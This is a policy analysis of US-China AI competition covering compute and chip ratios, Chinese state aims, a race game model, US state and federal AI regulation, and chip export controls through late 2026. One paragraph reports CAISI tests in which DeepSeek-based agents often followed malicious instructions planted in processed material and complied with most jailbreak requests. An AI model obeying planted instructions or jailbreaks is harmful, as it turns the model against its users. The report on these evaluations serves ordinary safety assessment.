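In November 2026, the American government and AI companies tried to close several of the routes by which Chinese developers get American technology. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists three: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of American models. Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months as a result. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as an upper limit. The models Chinese developers release in 2027 will be the first good test of these forecasts.

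### Counting chips

The American lead in compute is much larger. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one and considers it the country's real advantage, because AI systems now do part of AI research and more chips allow more experiments. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates the compute lead at roughly seven to one and the lead in models at six to nine months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the compute lead at ten to one.

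Analysts calculate ratios like this by estimating how many chips each country has and weighting them by speed. Epoch AI traces the chips through customs records. It can do this because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan before shipping them elsewhere. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). So the compute gap was widening in 2026, while the AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in cyber skills that year than in 2025.

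China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their total computing power, so its average chip is little more than half as powerful as the world average. Epoch attributes this to weaker chip models and export rules.

Chip counts based on customs records have gaps, most of which make China look weaker than it is. For example, these counts miss smuggled chips. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Taiwanese records are also a poor guide to how many chips Huawei makes in China, and a chip that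 a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre is counted as Malaysian.

The nine-to-one ratio also overstates the advantage of any single American company, because several frontier developers share the American total. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research speeds up by less than that, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack thinks 3.5 times the compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. That is still a big advantage, but it doesn't establish whether the United States could slow down safely.

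### Money and use

The United States is even further ahead in investment. Stanford's AI Index counted $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China. Private investment understates China's total because the state supplies more of the money there, but the known public sums are far too small to close the gap. The national AI fund that China set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI over three years. That was large by Chinese standards, but American companies such as Google and Microsoft spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

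China may lead the United States in AI adoption. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Many of those robots use little AI, so the figures are better evidence of China's ability to automate than of its use of frontier models. American companies are stronger in office software and paid AI services.

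Chinese models could also win customers without being the best. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Arbel and Tokson observe that users care about cost and speed as well as intelligence, and that Chinese developers have had to become efficient because they lack chips.

*Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how America's lead in chips and data centres helps Chinese models spread, because anyone can run an open-weight Chinese model on an American cloud service. If a company in Brazil runs Kimi on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, American companies supply the hardware but not the model. A single market-share figure for the "American stack" would hide this difference.

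### What the Chinese government wants

Official Chinese policy emphasizes using AI most. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should be self-reliant in AI and strongly oriented towards applications. That August, the State Council published its AI+ Initiative, a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its main targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

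The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. In its recommendations for the plan, published in October 2025, the Party called for carrying out AI+ across the economy and seizing the "commanding heights" of AI applications. The recommendations set no date for reaching AGI, but the Party also called for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, so its aims go beyond applying existing AI in industry.

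The way Chinese officials allocate compute also suggests that they are not rushing to build AGI. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably gather its best chips in one or two laboratories. Chinese local governments instead hand out vouchers that help small companies rent computing power, and a national programme spreads data centres across eight regional hubs. In 2025, regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Officials seem to have valued independence from American suppliers more than a quick gain in computing power.

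Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, Kyle Chan of Brookings and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh all think Chinese state policy aims mainly at useful applications of AI. In the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Chan and R. David Edelman discuss why the two countries took different approaches. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Beijing's priorities and limits on what the industry can do lead Chinese developers to compete in ways other than building the most capable model.

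Chinese developers may concentrate on cheap, practical models because Beijing prefers applications or because they lack the chips for anything else. If Beijing's preference is the reason, China would keep its present course even with plenty of chips. If the chip shortage is the reason, more chips would lead developers to pursue frontier models. Most of the evidence fits both explanations.

Statements by Chinese company leaders suggest that their companies are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a step towards superintelligence. Zhipu also describes AGI as its goal. Executives may exaggerate to impress investors and recruits, but Liang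 had less reason than most to do so because DeepSeek had taken no outside investment.

Some leading Chinese AI developers openly say they are behind. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a 20% chance or less that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. Lin said American companies could devote enormous computing power to research on the next generation, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve existing customers. Such remarks could be a way to seek more state support, but they are consistent with the chip counts.

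There are also signs that the state cares about the frontier. In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Readers of the 2017 plan faced the same ambiguity. The city of Beijing has also had a policy to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* since 2023. These commitments are modest compared with the trillion-dollar programme that Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted from the United States, but they show that Chinese officials have at least considered AGI.

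Military use is harder to judge. The Cairo Review's mid-2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* states that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with "little or no links" to the military. But a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Both claims could be partly right, since an army can use a civilian company's model, especially an open-weight one, without directing the company's research.

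### Is the race a fiction?

On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race is a "dangerous fiction" is mostly right about the Chinese state. The Chinese government has not announced a crash programme or concentrated its chips, and it lets its best companies publish their models for anyone to copy, including Americans. A government that expected the first country with AGI to rule the rest would be unlikely to allow this.

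Releasing models openly makes more sense for a country that is behind than for the leader. A company without the best model may gain more by giving its model away than by selling it, and a government that is behind has fewer secrets to protect. If a Chinese developer took the lead, the Chinese government might well change its mind about open releases. China could also have a secret programme, though a very large one would need chips that the country is short of.

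If China is not racing because it has no state programme to build AGI, then neither is the United States. The American government has no Manhattan Project for AGI, and the American companies trying to build it are private, as are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Yet few people would say that OpenAI and Anthropic are working slowly. The American companies differ from the Chinese ones mostly in having more money and chips, and their declared aims are much the same.

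Arbel and Tokson make a broader case than Ó hÉigeartaigh. They think "race" is the wrong word for any competition in AI, because it has no finish line and knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to stay ahead. They still think an American lead is worth having, as it would be in another important industry, but they object to giving up ordinary regulation to get it.

Their argument about leaks is convincing for models but weaker for chips. They acknowledge that countries have held leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because those technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. The American advantage in AI rests partly on chips that depend on the same things. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States can keep its lead if it tightens export controls and stops distillation, and could lose it otherwise.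 Anthropic would profit from both policies, but the distinction between what leaks and what does not is fair.

Recursive self-improvement is the other weak point, because it might widen a small lead faster than rivals could copy the leader's advances. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, because technologies usually meet diminishing returns and because hardware and electricity will limit growth. They may be right, but the claim that there is no finish line depends on this prediction. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept everything they say about the past and still think there is something to win.

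Chinese and American companies are competing over models and customers, and some on both sides are aiming for AGI. Their governments support them and worry about each other. The claim that the Chinese state is sprinting to AGI is much stronger, and policies that assume it need better evidence than a 2017 plan or a good benchmark score from DeepSeek.

### How a false belief could come true

Even a mistaken belief in a race can start one. Arbel and Tokson explain this with the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. When one government builds something for its own protection, another sees a threat and responds, and the response seems to confirm the first government's fears.

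Whether a government develops AI carefully can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose two governments can each be careful or sprint. If both are careful, each gets a benefit of 10. If both sprint, each gets 4, because they take more risks. If only one sprints, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Both governments prefer the outcome where both are careful, and a government that sees only a 10% chance of the other sprinting will be careful, since caution yields 9 on average and sprinting 7.6. Sprinting becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds one in three. At 50%, for example, it yields 6 and caution yields 5.

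Suppose China has no plan to sprint, but American officials hear so much about a Chinese AGI project that they put the chance of a Chinese sprint at 50%, and so they sprint. Once Chinese officials know this, their best response is to sprint too. Each country ends up with 4 instead of 10, and the American officials can point to China's sprint as evidence that they were right.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the value of sprinting alone. If it were 12 instead of 8, each government would do best to sprint whatever it believed about the other, and talk of a race would make no difference. People who expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage think the real situation is like this. The worry about a self-fulfilling race depends on the situation being closer to the first version, in which both sides would hold back if they trusted each other to do the same.

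The Cairo Review essay describes the arms race to AGI as a self-fulfilling prophecy already under way, citing DeepSeek's progress and Huawei's efforts to rebuild China's chip supply chain. Huawei is the better example, because the United States restricted its access to technology during Trump's first term and the company is now central to China's attempt to do without American chips. But China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2017, and Huawei was reacting to a loss of supplies, so American speeches alone might have had much less effect.

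DeepSeek is a poor example of American race talk influencing a Chinese company, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, wanted AGI for his own reasons. Such talk is more likely to change what the Chinese state does with these companies than what their founders want. If Beijing began to pool scarce chips in a few laboratories, stopped its best developers from publishing their model weights, or set a target date for AGI, the belief that China is sprinting toward AGI would become true, regardless of who started the race.

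## How does the language of leadership affect the regulation of AI in the United States?

Talk of American AI leadership has had its clearest effects inside the executive branch, where a president can order officials to act on it. It has been less persuasive in Congress and the states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure that supporters said the country needed to beat China, and California and New York later adopted laws on frontier AI.

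### Dominance as a test for rules

Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs, safety test results and protections for model weights to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

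Trump's order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the policy of dominance or stood in its way. Where a change could not be made immediately, agencies had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. Trump did not define dominance, so an official who thought safety testing made American models easier to sell could have kept a rule that a colleague would have scrapped. But officials were assigned only to find obstacles to dominance, not safeguards that dominance might require.

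In the order, Trump complained about barriers to innovation and about AI with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but he did not mention China or an AI race. Leadership can therefore serve as a reason to deregulate even when nobody names a rival.

In its July Action Plan, the White House extended the argument to the states. It said federal AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", although states could still pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. Axios read this as a nod to Senator Ted Cruz, whose attempt to block state AI laws had failed three weeks earlier. One critic told StateScoop that Cruz's ban had at least been clear, whereas the plan would let an agency review almost any discretionary grant by an arbitrary standard. The money at risk included a $45 billion broadband programme.

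### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri thinks policies like these bet that a country can win the race first and fix problems later. That bet succeeds only if an early lead lasts, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On a leaderboard where users choose the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, despite America's much larger supply of compute. The price of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold in about two years, which helped those who were behind. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs.

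This is good evidence that no single American advance stays exclusive for long. But American developers keep making new ones, and people who want the United States to race can be content with a lead that developers must keep renewing.

Abiri's evidence that regulation need not slow developers is more mixed, and much of it comes from other industries. A meta-analysis of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation, but a carmaker can spend years developing a cleaner engine, while the argument about AI concerns months. After Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to fund reviews, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A well-funded regulator can evidently work faster, but by most estimates a ten-month wait would still use up the whole American lead in AI.

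British financial companies got to market 40% sooner if they used a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which the regulator supervises a limited trial. Since a sandbox relaxes some requirements, its success could equally support lighter rules. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence on AI regulation, but the investors were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

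China offers the closest comparison. Since 2023 its government has required security assessments for generative AI services offered to the public, so Chinese developers work under more restraint than American opponents of regulation sometimes suggest. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot Ernie for about six months while they finished its assessment. Abiri uses the episode to show that China is no "wild west", but it also shows that oversight can delay a company by months. Most leading Chinese models later passed the assessment within weeks, once companies knew what documents to file.

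How much a rule slows a developer depends on where in the process it falls. Suppose a law makes companies wait two weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Every release then comes two weeks late, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next, because research continues during the wait. A rule that stops a company from training its next model, or from using the last one in its research, slows the company more because the delays add up. People who say that regulation will make the United States lose the race seldom specify which kind of rule they mean.

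Abiri's most persuasive argument is that racing without safeguards does not make a country safer. Safeguards protect people from their own country's companies as well as from enemies, and a dangerous capability released without them soon reaches rivals and criminals. A government that drops its rules to stay ahead of China takes on risks that remain even if it wins. This argument will not convince someone who expects the first country with AGI to dominate the rest.

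Abiri's evidence on whether race talk causes deregulation is mostly quotations. Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, partly to protect national security. But Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also said "we want to win against China", and other Democrats argued that guardrails would help the United States lead. We need to look at policy decisions to see whether such arguments worked.

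### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to stop frontier models from causing catastrophes. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, wanted developers to be able to shut their models down and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

Much of the technology industry opposed the bill, and some opponents appealed to national competition. Partners at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would discourage Americans from releasing open-weight models and so help China. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models because AI was so important to American competitiveness and national security.

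Other critics had objections unrelated to China. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared the bill would harm academic research and open-source software, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned but ill informed. Concern about China also did not determine a company's position. Amodei had warned about China, but Anthropic concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

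Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models did harm. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention China. He said California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but that is a claim about the state's leadership, not the country's. He also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security.

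Newsom may have found the argument about China convincing but left it out of his veto message, since a governor gives only the reasons he is willing to defend. He also had ordinary political reasons for caution, including the industry's importance to the state's economy and Pelosi's opposition. Opponents cited the race with China to argue against the safety bill, and the bill failed, but this does not show that their argument caused it to fail.

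The following year provides a better test because the governor and the industry were the same, but talk of a race had increased after DeepSeek released R1 and Trump published his Action Plan. OpenAI wrote to Newsom again in August 2025, this time invoking the space race when it asked him to align California's rules with federal and international ones. In September he signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt.

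| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 calculations, with the main duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Developer must write and follow one | Developer must publish and follow one |
| Power to stop a release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
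| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, including Li, and Wiener drew on it for the new bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which mostly required disclosures that the leading companies already made voluntarily. The race argument did not stop California from regulating frontier AI, but it may have helped keep the law modest.

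*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that in several states the strictest bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. Fear of losing to China could explain this, but so could ordinary lobbying, since companies also fight expensive rules in industries where China is no threat.

### The moratorium and its return

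In May 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz's version would have pressured states to comply by tying the moratorium to federal broadband money. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The vote makes the opposition look larger than it was. Cruz himself was among the 99. He had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and when she abandoned it, his side had no reason to go on record in support of a measure that would fail. Still, the argument about China had failed to hold a Republican majority together. Whatever the size of the threat from China, Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate, and many Republican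 governors wanted to keep their states' powers.

State legislators took the vote as encouragement. Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat in the New York Senate, told Pluribus News that states "really have a mandate now" to regulate AI. But *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that within five months House Republican leaders were considering preemption again, in the annual defence bill. Trump urged them on, writing that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Republicans objected again, and the leadership dropped the plan. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceding that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

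Trump then acted without Congress. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of 11 December, he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, its AI companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation". He complained specifically that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, that some state laws force ideological bias into models, and that some reach beyond state borders. The race made the matter sound urgent, but these complaints would be just as strong or weak if China had no AI industry.

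A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump had to work indirectly. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Secretary to list the "onerous" ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones. This is the most direct threat to SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure duties. Trump asked his advisers to draft a preemption law that would leave state child safety laws in place. Objections about child safety had helped defeat the moratorium.

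About a week after the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act. She had negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, and it set a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents. Its sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, was by then running for Congress and being targeted by Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* quotes the fund's co-leader, Josh Vlasto, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would "slow us in the race against China".

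Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a milder version of this argument in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*. She worries that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. Following different rules in many states is a real burden for a start-up, but her objection is weaker against the frontier laws in California and New York, which put their main duties on a handful of very large companies.

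### Preemption at a price

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for a national AI law. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update. This makes the leadership argument a constitutional one, since foreign policy belongs to the federal government. The framework would also have shielded developers from some lawsuits and created no new regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus could doom it. Meanwhile, the administration was pressing Republicans in Florida and Utah to drop their own AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

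In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, the most serious attempt at a bargain. It would block state laws for three years and replace the frontier rules of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois legislators had passed their bill only weeks earlier.

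A year before, Obernolte had supported the moratorium, which the Institute for Law & AI said would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". Now he was offering federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption cannot pass without votes from both parties. Obernolte's offer suggests that warnings about China were not enough to win those votes.

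By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that attached more conditions to overriding state AI laws. It would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither chamber acted in time for the midterm elections. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of a law before the elections to be almost gone.

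Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to remain a patchwork for now but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become possible. Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, therefore expects that only light regulation could become law. Trump also needs Democratic votes to preempt state laws, so each side can block what the other wants most, and state laws stay in force while they disagree.

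### Security in the name of rivalry

Competition with China has also helped some safety work survive. Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models. In June 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that Lutnick was renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk, but he still gave the centre a national security mission. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

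Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the new name as marking a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission had continued because both parties supported keeping American leadership while monitoring what AI can do. The two views are compatible. The testing body Biden created survived under an administration hostile to his AI policy, perhaps partly because it is useful against China.

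CAISI published its first major tests of Chinese models in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The first two results are ordinary safety findings that would help any company considering DeepSeek. But Lutnick announced the results as proof of American dominance, and a centre that has to supply such proof has less reason to publicise equally bad results for an American model.

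Protecting model weights should be the measure that most easily serves both competition with China and AI safety. A thief with a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and defences against Chinese spies also work against criminals. In the Action Plan, the White House told defence, intelligence and other agencies to help developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees, and called for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

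Yet politicians who invoke rivalry with China do not reliably support even the safeguards that would help the US compete, such as protecting model weights from theft. The same administration had revoked Biden's requirement that developers report how they protected their weights. SB 1047 would also have required protection against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and its opponents still said it would help China. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but it is one of the state laws that Trump's order put at risk.

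It is harder to tell whether rivalry has drawn attention away from accidents. Lutnick's list of risks for CAISI covered misuse and foreign influence, but not the possibility that a company might lose control of its own model. However, Biden's institute had also prioritized national security risks, and the Action Plan called for research on how to understand and control AI systems. A convincing case would need figures on how CAISI's staff spent their time before and after June 2025. California's SB 53 is more explicit about accidents. It requires a developer to tell the state if losing control of a frontier model causes death or injury, whether or not a foreign country was involved.

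## Why has the aim of keeping the lead produced opposite policies on chips?

Almost everyone in the American debate over chips wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether to sell China AI chips. Some want to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers so that those developers train weaker models. Others want Chinese developers to buy American chips so that they remain dependent on American companies. Washington has switched between these policies several times since 2022, and for much of 2026 it followed both.

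### Denial and spread

Supporters of denial want to keep advanced chips from China because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, and China cannot yet make enough good ones. If foreign companies stop selling to China, a Chinese developer has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Over time, the American lead in models should grow, or at least shrink more slowly. Biden's officials reasoned this way, and Dario Amodei still does. So does John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called China "our foremost enemy" and said that tighter controls would help protect America's lead in the AI race. Supporters of denial usually measure that lead by model capability, because they expect the best models to bring military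 power or AGI.

People who favour spreading American chips abroad measure the lead by market share. Nvidia's chips work best with the company's own programming tools, and engineers who have built systems on those tools find it expensive to switch to another maker's chips. Supporters argue that each sale in China keeps Chinese engineers in the American system, funds Nvidia's research and takes a customer from Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks holds a similar view, as did Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in July 2025, when he said he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology.

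Whether a sale weakens Huawei depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose Chinese companies want a million chips a year and Huawei can produce 300,000. If Nvidia sells them another 500,000, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China has 800,000 chips instead of 300,000. Nvidia takes customers from Huawei only once the two companies can supply more than China wants to buy. During a shortage, selling mostly adds to Chinese compute, as supporters of denial fear. Supporters of spread can answer that the shortage will end and that Chinese engineers denied American chips will by then have learned to do without them, but this will not persuade someone who expects AGI by 2028.

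### From the first controls to the H200

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making them. The limits applied only to chips above a certain performance, so Nvidia designed weaker ones for the Chinese market. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's leading chip with slower connections to other chips. When officials banned the H800 a year later, Nvidia produced the H20, which had much less processing power but plenty of memory.

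In January 2025, a week before leaving office, Biden's officials extended the controls to the whole world with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This "diffusion rule" would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. The officials wanted to keep powerful models from malicious actors while giving "secure and responsible" foreign buyers access, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). The rule aimed to keep the technology from China while letting it spread elsewhere under supervision. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote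 Access* (2026).

Trump's officials reversed their policy on the H20 within months. In April 2025, they stopped sales to China by requiring a licence. In July, they told Nvidia they would grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Lutnick's talk of addiction gave Chinese regulators another reason to discourage companies from buying the chip.

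In December 2025, Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 on the government's main measure, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. The Commerce Department put the policy into effect on 15 January through a rule in the Federal Register (2026). Officials would now decide applications to sell such chips to China case by case, rather than presume that they would refuse them.

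The conditions mostly protect American customers. Nvidia must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Commerce officials justified the rule as necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Moolenaar later used much the same argument for tightening the controls.

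The priority for American customers had been controversial only weeks before. Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to keep the Gain AI Act out of the 2025 defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and as a law it would have been harder to undo than a rule the administration can change itself.

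Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler does not seem to have been the obstacle, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say he pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. The Chinese government required its own import licences and did not let the first chips through to ByteDance and Tencent until August, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

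### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that they paid for time on chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which gave them the computing power without the chips entering China. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Chip sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million points on the government's performance measure, or about 760 H200 chips. That is enough for a good deal of research, but far too little to train a frontier model quickly.

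| What a Chinese company might try | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips | Needs a licence, which officials presume they will refuse |
| Buying H200s for use in China | Officials decide case by case, but Nvidia said in November that it would stop selling them |
| Renting chips abroad | The data centre's supplier needs a licence above the threshold |
| Buying through Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Exports to these countries need a licence, with an exception for American companies |
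| Ordering its own chip designs from a foreign factory | Factories face stricter checks on who designed the chips |

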